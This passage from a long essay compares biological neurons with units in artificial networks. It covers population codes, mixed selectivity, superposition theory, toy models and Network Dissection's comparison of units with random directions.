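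If two numbers describe each face, a neuron with the axis (2, 1) responds identically to the faces (1, 0) and (0, 2), since both give a sum of 2. A second neuron with the axis (1, −1) responds differently to them, with sums of 1 and −2. If each neuron represents how far a face lies along its axis, enough neurons with different axes together represent the whole face.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code" for recognising individuals, and point out that researchers had long proposed population codes for faces. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic pictures of monkeys. It found neurons tuned mainly to local features, with very little selectivity for combinations, which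 is closer to Barlow's mouth and nose cells than to Chang and Tsao's account. On either account, each neuron contributes its own content to the representation of the face.

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that the axis calculated from a neuron's responses to faces is distinct from the one calculated from its responses to other objects. This suggests a more serious problem, because the same firing rate would then mean one thing when the monkey is looking at a face and another when it is looking at a chair. The population might still represent both by composition, but only if something else in the brain keeps track of which axis applies.

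### Patterns that have to be read together

In *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, MacLean and Hatsopoulos place population codes on a spectrum. It runs from codes like the population vector, which add up the contributions of individually informative neurons, to codes in which a single neuron carries no information and only the joint activity does. They think the cortex uses something in between, and compare it to the number 12. The digits 1 and 2 each have a meaning, and 12 means something different from either, but you have to know the digits to work out what 12 means.

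Two neurons can together carry information that neither carries alone. Suppose that in situation A, either both fire or neither does, with equal probability. In situation B, exactly one fires, and each is equally likely to do so. Each neuron fires half the time in both situations, so we can't distinguish the situations at all by watching one neuron, but we can always distinguish them by watching both.

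Something like this happens in real brains, though less starkly. MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe an experiment in which the spike counts of pairs of motor neurons were more correlated when a monkey planned a two-part movement in advance than when it planned the parts one at a time. This happened even when the changes in the neurons' firing rates were the same. They also describe a view that motor cortex is a machine that moves through a sequence of states, starting from different states for different movements, and that its individual neurons carry no important content. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* defends that kind of view against explanations based on tuning.

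Only the first kind of code and the "12" kind fit the account of basic and higher-order vehicles. The pattern in the two-neuron code is made up of neurons but gets no content from them.

However, features that are directions cannot work like the two-neuron code, because their units cannot all carry no information about the property. The average reading along a direction is the weighted sum of its units' averages. If that reading is higher for pictures of dogs than for other pictures, at least one unit's average must also differ between them. That unit therefore correlates with dogs at least slightly, though this is much less than representing dogs.

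Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, fall between these extremes. They have what Rigotti and colleagues called mixed selectivity, which *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes as encoding a combination of variables. The mixing can be linear, so a neuron's response is a weighted sum of, say, colour and motion. More often it is nonlinear, so the effect of colour depends on the motion.

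*Neural population coding* describes how nonlinear mixing makes some things much easier to read out. Suppose a monkey must press a button when dots are red or moving left, but not both. One neuron fires 1 for red and another fires 1 for leftward motion. A downstream cell that fires when a weighted sum of the two reaches a threshold cannot do the task. The threshold must be above zero so that the cell stays silent for dots that are neither, and each weight must reach the threshold on its own. The two weights together then reach it too, so the cell also fires for dots that are both. With a third neuron that fires 1 only for red dots moving left, the cell can add the first two and subtract twice the third, which gives 0 for neither, 1 for only one and 0 for both.

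That third neuron represents "red and moving left", so a single neuron can have mixed selectivity and still represent something. It is harder to say what neurons represent when each one responds to several variables with its own set of weights. We can always write a formula for when such a neuron fires, but it is not clear that the formula describes anything the brain uses.

Not all neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports some neurons selective only for a number, its order or a decision, and others selective for combinations of these. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes selectivity that was random and nonlinearly mixed at first and became simpler and more structured over days of learning. How mixed the neurons look may therefore depend on when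 researchers record them during training.

### Does the whole population do the explaining?

Some neuroscientists now hold that the brain's essential unit of computation is the activity of populations of neurons rather than the single neuron, a view called the population doctrine. Burnston uses research of this kind in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* to argue against what he calls algorithmic homuncularism, the idea that distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents and that the causal steps between them match the steps of an algorithm. He attributes this idea to Shea.

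Burnston's main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw a field of coloured dots, some of which moved together, and a cue told them whether to respond to the colour or the motion. They answered by moving their eyes left or right. Most of the recorded prefrontal neurons responded to several of the relevant variables, so no group represented only motion or only colour.

The researchers used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a population's activity varies most. They kept the first 12 directions and looked for the combinations that best tracked colour, motion, context and choice. Colour and motion both affected the population whatever the cue, but only the feature that the cue made relevant pushed its activity towards a choice. They then trained an artificial network on the same task and found that the cue changed which kind of input could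 move the network towards a decision.

Shea thinks the inputs here have two vehicles, one for context and one that carries both colour and motion. Burnston asks why there should not be three, or only one. Since the same neurons contribute to everything, he sees no privileged way to divide them, either in space or into successive stages. Patterns across the whole population explain the monkey's behaviour, and those patterns do not break down into parts with their own contents.

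Part of this argument relies too heavily on principal components analysis. Because the method uses every recorded neuron, it would describe each trial in terms of the whole recorded population even if half the neurons represented only colour and the other half only motion. The important evidence is the researchers' separate finding that individual neurons carried mixed signals. It is also unclear what counts as the whole population. Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, complains that a population is often just whichever neurons someone managed to record at once, from a few tens to hundreds of thousands.

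Another of Burnston's examples does not have this weakness. The activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with the value of the option a monkey chooses, which could mean that they represent that value. Hunt and colleagues found that this correlation disappeared once they accounted for how quickly activity across the population built up during the trial, which was faster when more was at stake. The neurons' apparent representation of the chosen option's value may therefore have been a by-product of the population's activity, although their correlations with the values of particular objects remained after the same adjustment.

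Burnston still thinks there are real vehicles in the brain. On his view, a system has distinct vehicles for colour and motion if changes in each affect its activity differently and those effects help it do its task. The same neurons can take part in both. These vehicles closely resemble a network's features, since they are different directions in the activity of the same set of cells. He accepts that single neurons carry information about several variables at once, but denies that we can assign a neuron just one of them as its content.

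Edwards's earlier work offers a reply to Burnston. He argues that a pattern can represent something only to whatever receives it. He imagines a million cells in the visual cortex, of which 73,456 are active. Perhaps 6,228 of the active cells send signals to a given cell in the temporal lobe, and a different set of 18,992 send signals to one in the prefrontal cortex. Nothing receives the whole pattern. Each active cell's signal goes to many places and combines with different signals in each, so Edwards concludes that the signal must mean something by itself, much as a simple statement does. On his account, the meaning of a receiving cell's input depends on which signals arrive and which do not.

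Edwards is right that a pattern that nothing receives cannot explain much. But his conclusion about single cells does not follow. Letters also combine differently in different words, yet they have no meaning of their own. A cell that adds up its inputs with different weights responds, to a first approximation, to a direction in the activity of the cells that reach it. Edwards's argument therefore supports individual neurons no better than it supports directions that some cell responds to.

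### Do researchers assume that neurons are basic?

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test whether scientists who talk about representations in the brain agree on roughly where to find them. The survey was completed by 736 people, and they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

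In one of their experiments, some participants read that a microelectrode had recorded a single neuron's response to faces, and others read that a scanner had measured the response of a whole brain area. All of them rated their agreement with six descriptions of the activity on a seven-point scale, such as that it "represented" the faces, "carried information" about them or "responded" to them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the single neuron and the whole area. Neuroscientists and psychologists agreed that the brain responded to faces, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. Yet a very large majority of participants said that cognition involves representations.

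Favela and Machery conclude that researchers have no particular expectation about the scale of neural representations. The result could also mean that participants believe in representations at several scales, as MacLean and Hatsopoulos do. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody had to compare a neuron with an area as a candidate. Still, the survey does not support the idea that neuroscientists apply the word "representation" only to neurons and treat everything else as built from them.

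In another of the experiments, psychologists were less willing to say that a brain area represented its stimulus when it responded to houses as well as faces. The difference was not significant among neuroscientists. Many psychologists might therefore refuse to call a polysemantic unit, such as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a representation, while many neuroscientists might accept the term.

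### Where a unit is least like a neuron

Even if the brain were built exactly as Barlow thought, a unit might be the wrong thing to compare with a neuron. Biological neurons communicate in spikes, while an MLP neuron produces one number for each token position. People usually treat that number as a firing rate, which leaves out timing. MacLean and Hatsopoulos report that pairs of neurons in the visual cortex synchronise their spikes when the features they respond to belong to one coherent stimulus. The activations of MLP neurons can be correlated across inputs, so a network could have joint codes, but those codes cannot depend on two spikes arriving within a few milliseconds of each other.

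A biological neuron may also compute more than a single unit in a neural network does. *Mind Causality* estimates that a neuron has perhaps 20,000 inputs, all of which influence one stream of output spikes. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that single cells compute and store much more than standard network models allow. If that is right, a neuron might be more like a small network than a unit, and some part of it might represent something on its own.

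Biological neurons are also physically separate cells, whereas an MLP neuron is a position in a list. The model computes its value at every token position with the same weights, so it has a thousand values for a passage of a thousand tokens, while a biological neuron has one output at a time. According to the neuron doctrine, every cause in the brain has to pass through neurons. In a transformer, information can bypass a whole layer's MLP neurons through the residual stream, so the argument that neurons must matter because everything passes through them doesn't carry over.

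The comparison between units and neurons is weakest for residual-stream coordinates. A coordinate has no threshold or output of its own, and in theory nothing sets it apart from other directions in the stream. It holds a running total, which perhaps resembles the total input arriving at a neuron, if it resembles anything in the brain. Recordings of concept cells give us some reason to look for content in single MLP neurons, but hardly any reason to expect it in a single coordinate of the stream.

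## What mathematics and small trained models show

There is a mathematical reason for treating residual-stream coordinates differently from MLP neurons. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a layer's activity is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly one content is present in the input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write it in a form like this:

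h(x) ≈ f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_m(x) w_m

Here x is the input, h(x) is the vector of unit activations and m is the number of features. Each w is a direction, and each f is a number that measures how strongly the matching content is present. If a layer of two units uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for French text and (0.8, −0.6) for mentions of a dog, a French sentence about a dog would produce activity close to (1.4, 0.2).

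Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction of this kind, from a weak version, in which only some do. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which counts against the strong version because a circle takes two dimensions. Most of the theory below needs only the weak version, because it concerns only features that have directions.

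In the formula, units serve only as the coordinates we use to write each vector. Whether it matters that a direction lies along a unit's axis depends on what the network does next.

### When a layer's axes matter

Suppose a layer has two units, and the rest of the network only takes weighted sums of their activations. The direction (1, 0) represents cats and (0, 1) represents cars, and a later unit detects cats using weights (1, 0). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts cats at (0.71, 0.71) and cars at (−0.71, 0.71). If the later unit's weights are also rotated, to (0.71, 0.71), its output doesn't change. For a cat, each unit in the layer contributes 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, so the later unit still gets 1. For a car, the two contributions cancel, so it still gets 0.

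This works for any rotation R, any activity h and any weights v:

(Rv) · (Rh) = v · h

The dot stands for a weighted sum of this kind. The total stays the same because rotating two vectors together changes neither their lengths nor the angle between them.

The rotation does, however, change what each unit responds to. Before it, one unit responded to cats and the other to cars. Afterwards, the first unit's activation rises for cats and falls for cars, and the second's rises for both. Shi and colleagues use this kind of rotation to show that units can be polysemantic even when features do not overlap, since the directions for cats and cars are still at right angles. Someone who recorded the units would find single contents in one version of the network and mixtures in the other, although both versions compute exactly the same thing. In a layer like this, the number of contents a unit has depends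 on an arbitrary choice of axes. The residual stream is such a layer in theory, though not quite in practice.

A nonlinear function on each unit removes this freedom. If the activity is (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). If we rotate the activity by 45 degrees first, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so rotating the surrounding weights cannot undo the effect of rotating the units, which is why MLP neurons have a privileged basis. We can still swap two neurons, or double one neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, but these changes don't mix neurons.

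A privileged basis allows a neuron's axis to be a feature, as Barez and colleagues point out, but doesn't guarantee it. ReLU acts on each neuron separately whether the neuron responds to one property or ten.

### Storing more features than there are units

A space with n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a layer of n units represents m features and m is larger than n, some of the feature directions must overlap. We can see what this costs by reading the activity along one feature's direction, w_i, with every direction scaled to length 1:

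w_i · h = f_i + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (w_i · w_j) f_j)

The first term is the strength of the feature we wanted. The remaining terms are interference from other features that are active at the same time and whose directions are not at right angles to w_i. Spreading the directions out can reduce interference only so far. According to Shi and colleagues, the sum of the squared overlaps, counting each pair once in each order, is at least m(m − n)/n.

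Superposition works because interference only causes errors when features are active. The simplest case has two features and one unit, with activity h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The next layer recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both values are correct unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both values are 0. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on 1 input in 400. A network that used the unit only for the first feature and always gave 0 for the second would be wrong on 1 input in 20.

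In this example, the positive part of the unit's range carries one content and the negative part another. If both parts count as vehicles, something smaller than a unit carries content, which conflicts with the idea that units are basic. An MLP neuron with ReLU can't be divided this way because it has no negative range, but residual-stream coordinates and MLP output coordinates can.

Reading either feature accurately from this unit requires a nonlinear step. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear reading explains at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer can recover almost perfectly.

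### Five features in two units

A layer of two units can hold five features if their directions are 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon. Each unit's response to each feature is then as follows:

| Feature | Angle | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

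If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the activity is (1, 0). Reading along feature 1's direction correctly gives 1, but reading along the directions of features 2 and 5 gives 0.31, and along those of features 3 and 4 gives −0.81. If feature 2 is also active with the same strength, the activity is (1.31, 0.95) and the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1.

ReLU removes the negative readings. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 before the ReLU removes the small positive ones too, so a neighbour that is active alone no longer registers as feature 1. But when feature 1 is active alone, the threshold also lowers its reading from 1 to 0.69.

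Some pairs of features cause much larger errors than others when both are active. With neighbours 1 and 2, the threshold happens to cancel the interference exactly, and both read 1. With features 1 and 3, each reduces the other's reading to 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the network would miss both. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each. After subtracting the threshold, it still reads 0.31, so the network would weakly detect a feature that is not present.

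Sparsity makes this interference tolerable. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. A network that gave one unit each to two features and dropped the other three would lose at least one active feature on about 14% of inputs. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs, so interference is common.

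The pentagon also shows that features can consist of units without the units having single contents. Each of the five directions consists of activity in the two units, and each has one content because we assigned it one. But the first unit responds to all five features and the second to four. Rotating the pentagon would not give either unit a single content. A unit does not respond to a feature only when the feature's direction is at right angles to the unit's axis. No two directions in a regular pentagon lie on the same line, so each unit responds to at least four features at any angle.

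The features don't require the units to have any particular contents, because turning the pentagon changes the mixture of features in each unit but leaves the features' contents and everything the network outputs unchanged. This counts against a possible defense of semantic composition, which is that each unit represents a weighted mixture of features and the features get their contents from the two mixtures. The table does contain enough information to work out the features from the mixtures, since its rows list the units that make up each feature and its columns list the features that affect each unit. But we could also work out the same features from the new mixtures after a turn, just as we can get 12 from 7 + 5 or from 8 + 4.

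That argument applies only to units we are free to rotate. The ReLU in the example acts on the five readings rather than on the two units, so the units are more like residual-stream coordinates than MLP neurons.

### How many directions fit

Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be at right angles, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. If we pick two directions at random, the chance that their overlap exceeds a small number ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). A set of m random directions has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if m is less than e^(nε²/4), the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than ε is less than 1. There must therefore be a set of m directions in which no pair overlaps by more than ε.

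If directions can overlap by up to 0.1, at least about 22,000 fit in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million fit in 8,000, since doubling the number of dimensions squares this guaranteed minimum.

However, each pair of directions in this count is only nearly at right angles, and interference from many active features adds up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent red, green and blue. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red with only one-third of full red has the same vector as a salmon with full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, and no method of reading the vector could tell them apart. If at most two of the three can be active at once, every remaining colour has its own vector, but salmon and white can no longer be represented.

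They also calculate how many features can be active at once before reading fails. In their model, each feature is either on or off, and reading succeeds if a threshold and ReLU leave exactly the active features above zero. If the directions for m features are well spread and features become active at random, n units can handle on the order of n/log m active features. If every combination has to work, the limit is only about √n. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 units, and every pair overlaps by one-seventh, positively or negatively. A threshold of six-sevenths picks out all six active features in one case they show, but their formula guarantees success for every combination only up to three active features.

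The number of units needed also depends on how the features are read out. According to Shi and colleagues, if a fixed set of weighted sums has to recover every combination of k active features, the number of units needed grows almost as fast as k². If the features are instead recovered by searching for the smallest set that explains the activity, a number roughly proportional to k is enough. A researcher can run that kind of search on recorded activity, but the next layer of a network takes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function once. Some features that a researcher recovers may therefore be unavailable to the network itself, and those features would not be vehicles in the strict sense.

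### Superposition in toy models

These calculations show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. The idea in its current form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to see when superposition would appear.

Each input in these experiments is a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature. In the usual version, every number is 0 with some fixed probability, which is the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to reproduce it:

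x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the feature directions. Multiplying x by W gives the hidden activity, and multiplying that by Wᵀ reads each feature from the activity along its direction. The biases, b, act as thresholds. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers choose. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrange its directions.

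When five features share two hidden units and are active all the time, the network keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, it stores additional features along overlapping directions. A feature gets its own dimension, shares dimensions with others or is not stored, and it can switch abruptly between these outcomes as sparsity or importance changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change.

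Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found the same abrupt changes when they repeated the experiment with two or three features. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and kept the best one. They also trained a larger network of the same type, with six hidden units and 20 features that were each active 10% of the time, and it kept ten of the features.

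The directions often form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues found pairs pointing in opposite directions, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms (a square antiprism has eight corners, in two squares twisted relative to each other). A large layer may contain several of these shapes, each at right angles to the rest. To describe how features share space, the researchers calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

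D_i = |w_i|² / (the sum, over all features j, of (ŵ_i · w_j)²)

|w_i| is the length of the feature's direction, and ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps for each feature add up to 1 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 2.5, so each gets two-fifths. Features in opposite pairs get half a dimension, those in triangles get two-thirds and those in tetrahedra get three-quarters.

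These shapes depend on how the experiment is set up. Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, used a quadratic model in place of ReLU and got one large block of overlapping features where the original networks formed several small shapes. In their model, features share dimensions only if their values are more prone to extremes than a bell curve's, meaning that the average fourth power is more than three times the square of the average second power. Sparse features usually meet this condition because they are nearly always zero and occasionally far from it. When Prieto and colleagues made the features correlated, related features formed clusters and circles and sometimes helped reconstruct one another instead of interfering.

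In every toy model, researchers choose the features in advance. The experiments are good evidence about how training arranges features when the data consist of many separate, mostly inactive properties, but they cannot show whether ordinary text or images can be divided into such properties.

### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden units discussed so far only store features, but MLP neurons have to compute new ones. Because rotation is not available there, each neuron might seem to need its own content.

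In a small experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of positive and negative numbers. The obvious method uses two neurons for each number, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). The network had fewer neurons than numbers, and when the inputs were sparse (mostly zero), it learned to share neurons among the numbers. A neuron that helped compute one absolute value sometimes also raised the output for an unrelated number. A second neuron then pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

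Shi and colleagues describe a larger example, a network that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. It computes, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. Each ReLU neuron receives a random selection of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are present. To check whether features A and B are both present, we average the outputs of the neurons that receive both.

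If only A and B are present, each neuron that receives both has a value of 2 − 1 = 1, so the average over this group is also 1. If only A is present, each has a value of 0. If A and C are present, a neuron in the group is active only if it also receives C, and few do. The feature "A and B" is spread over many neurons, each of which contributes to many other pairs. So MLP neurons can have mixed contents even though ReLU singles out their axes.

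The proof that this works applies to extremely large networks. One of its formulas contains the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which is about 25 billion for a million features, so the proof gives little idea of how many neurons a practical network would need.

Computing features takes far more room than storing them. The number of directions that fit into a layer can grow exponentially with its width. But Shi and colleagues report that Adler and Shavit showed that the number of pairs a network of width n can test grows no faster than about n²/log n, if the network has a fixed number of layers and the designer must be able to assign any pair to any output. This is because a layer has only about n² weights, each able to hold only a few bits, and together they have to specify which pair goes to which output. Networks built for one particular task can sometimes do better.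 Even so, a layer may well store more features than any layer of the same size could compute at once.

It is less certain whether training finds circuits like these. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the inputs were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the experiment's design had mixed some of the other inputs into each target. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

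Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the task again without the mixing. When training minimised the squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises one large error much more than several small ones, the inputs shared neurons, with each input using five to seven of the 50 neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons used by another, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network carried its features in patterns over several neurons, but it did not do so when trained for the slightly different goal of minimising squared error.

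Superposition also complicates the connections between features. In the pentagon, features 1 and 2 have an effective connection of 0.31 only because their directions overlap, and it contributes nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They regard these connections as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its response to one example, because the weights alone do not show which connections are useful and which are side effects.

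Features can appear without any training. Hänni and colleagues showed that in a sufficiently wide layer with suitable random weights, a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs can indicate whether both features in any given pair are present. A probe could therefore find "red and square" in a network that had never learned or used it.

### Mixed neurons where there is room to spare

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Features at right angles may not lie along the axes, as in the example with cats and cars. Another cause is what Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe their experiments with small networks that have at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have its own neuron.

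Before training, each neuron has small random weights, so it responds slightly more strongly to some features than to others. Training tends to strengthen these differences. If two features happen to activate the same neuron most strongly at the start, that neuron may come to represent both. Noise, or a penalty that encourages the network to represent each feature with few neurons, can then keep both features on that neuron even though other neurons are free.

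Collisions like this could be fairly common. If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would have no feature. This is only an illustration, since real features would not be assigned independently.

The cause of the mixing affects what we can conclude from it. If a layer has fewer neurons than features, no rearrangement could give each feature its own neuron. If the mixing is incidental, a different random start might have produced neurons that each represent one feature, so the mixing is little evidence of how the network has to represent things.

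Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex might have yet another explanation. Mixing there makes the population's activity vary along more dimensions than the task has variables, as the extra neuron for red dots moving left did, whereas superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions. The standard theories also assume different kinds of data. In an experiment on mixed selectivity, every variable has a value on every trial, but features in superposition are mostly inactive. Mixed neurons in the brain and in a network may therefore look alike for unrelated reasons.

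### From toy models to large ones

Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Those models contain many polysemantic neurons, but any of the causes above could produce them. Sparse autoencoders find more candidate features than a layer has dimensions, but an autoencoder can also produce interpretable latents from activity that contains no superposition.

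Somewhat more direct evidence comes from the two ends of a language system, where words go in and come out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "tie" is close to a sum of several recurring directions, and the most important ones relate to clothing and the results of competitions. At the output end, Liu and colleagues argued that if feature directions are spread evenly over n dimensions, their squared overlaps average 1/n, and a model's error should also fall as 1/n as the model gets wider, which is an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report that the fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

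The agreement is impressive, but the analysis treated each token as a feature and examined only the final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so overlap is unavoidable there. The analysis did not cover the intermediate layers, where a model would represent topics or facts.

The amount of superposition may also depend on a model's design. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Chaudhari and colleagues built toy versions with the same total number of weights as an ordinary toy model. They found that fewer features shared each dimension as the number of experts grew, and that the abrupt phase changes disappeared. The networks with few experts made larger errors than the ordinary one, but the gap narrowed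 as experts were added. The researchers measured overlap between features, not whether features line up with individual units, so a unit in these networks might still respond to several things.

To demonstrate superposition in a large model, researchers would have to identify more features in a layer than it has dimensions and show that a single method can accurately read all of them. Even then, it would be unclear whether the model itself uses them.

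## Recordings of what single units respond to

An MLP neuron could represent one thing, several things or nothing, so researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which is common. Like the connectionists who looked for microfeatures, they rank many inputs by how strongly each activates a unit and look for what the top inputs have in common. They label the unit with that shared property and test the label on new inputs.

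A good test of a label works in both directions. If the label is "French text", new French passages should activate the unit, and new passages that activate it should be French. A unit that responds only to French recipes would not respond to most French passages, and one that responds to both French and legal documents would be active for English contracts. The test matters because the top-ranked examples are a small sample. If a unit is active on 10,000 tokens and a researcher reads the top 20, the label is based on 0.2% of those tokens.

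A large language model has too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers often have another language model write the labels. They then measure how well each label predicts the unit's activation on text that wasn't used to write it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that even random structure can score highly on this kind of test. A label's score therefore means little without a comparison, such as the score of a random direction in the same layer.

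### Units and random directions

Two early studies of image classifiers made that comparison and reached opposite conclusions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the images x that gave the highest value of each of these:

For unit i: φ(x) · e_i

For a random direction v: φ(x) · v

Here φ(x) is the layer's activity for an image, and e_i is the axis of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs, using images that neither network had seen in training. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the top photographs for random directions looked about as meaningful as those for units. They concluded that most of the information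 about meaning is in the whole space of activity rather than in individual units.

They judged the images by eye and gave no scores. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to score units automatically. They put together a set of images in which most labels mark the exact pixels that show a concept. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The networks they tested are convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every location in an image and so produces a map of activations. For each unit, the researchers highlighted the locations with the top 0.5% of its activations across the whole set and compared them with the labelled pixels:

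IoU = (pixels both highlighted and labelled) / (pixels highlighted, labelled or both)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score for that concept was above 0.04. If it passed for several concepts, it kept the label with the highest score.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes. They then rotated the axes at random, which removed no information but made each new axis a mixture of the original units, and scored the new axes the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

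Both results could hold, because the top few images are weak evidence about the rest of the ranking. Suppose that one unit responds to lamps and another to waterfalls, each with activations of up to 10, and that a direction gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Images of lamps can then score up to 8 along this direction, and images of waterfalls up to 6. If no image contains both, every image that scores above 6 shows a lamp. Someone who saw only those images would take the direction for a lamp detector, although both lamps and waterfalls produce lower scores.

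*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same study, reports cases like this. One rotated axis seemed to detect heads consistently in its top images, but over the whole dataset it matched heads less well than a single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues had noted that their own analysis covered only some of the inputs.

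The two studies also used different standards. Someone looking at a row of images can pick out any property they share, while Network Dissection can detect only the human concepts on its list. The 80% drop therefore shows that units match those concepts much better than random directions do, but some rotated axes may have responded consistently to things that were not on the list.

The choice of layer may matter as well. Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about the high layers of a network. In a network like AlexNet, the highest layers are fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden units in such layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image generated to activate one of these units as strongly as possible showed a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If a layer's units already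 respond to mixtures of concepts, combinations of those units would be only slightly harder to interpret than the units themselves.

I find Network Dissection the more informative study because it compares units with directions over a whole dataset. It shows that, in at least some layers, training aligns concepts people can name with the axes of single units. The arithmetic of weighted sums could not show that units differ from other directions in this way. This evidence applies to layers with a privileged basis, such as layers of MLP neurons, and not to residual-stream coordinates.

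The later layers do not need this alignment. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained its upper layers, once on the original activity and once on a rotated version. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activity and 51.7% with the rotated version. Alignment also varies with the design of the network. When the researchers tripled the number of units in the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, detectors for many more concepts appeared while accuracy stayed about the same, as we would expect from superposition. Increasing the number to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

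### How much a label leaves out

People judged 194 of the 256 units in that last layer to be interpretable after looking at the images that activated each unit most strongly. Another group agreed with the human-written labels for these units 91% of the time, and with Network Dissection's labels 71% of the time. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, the figures were 82% and 37%.

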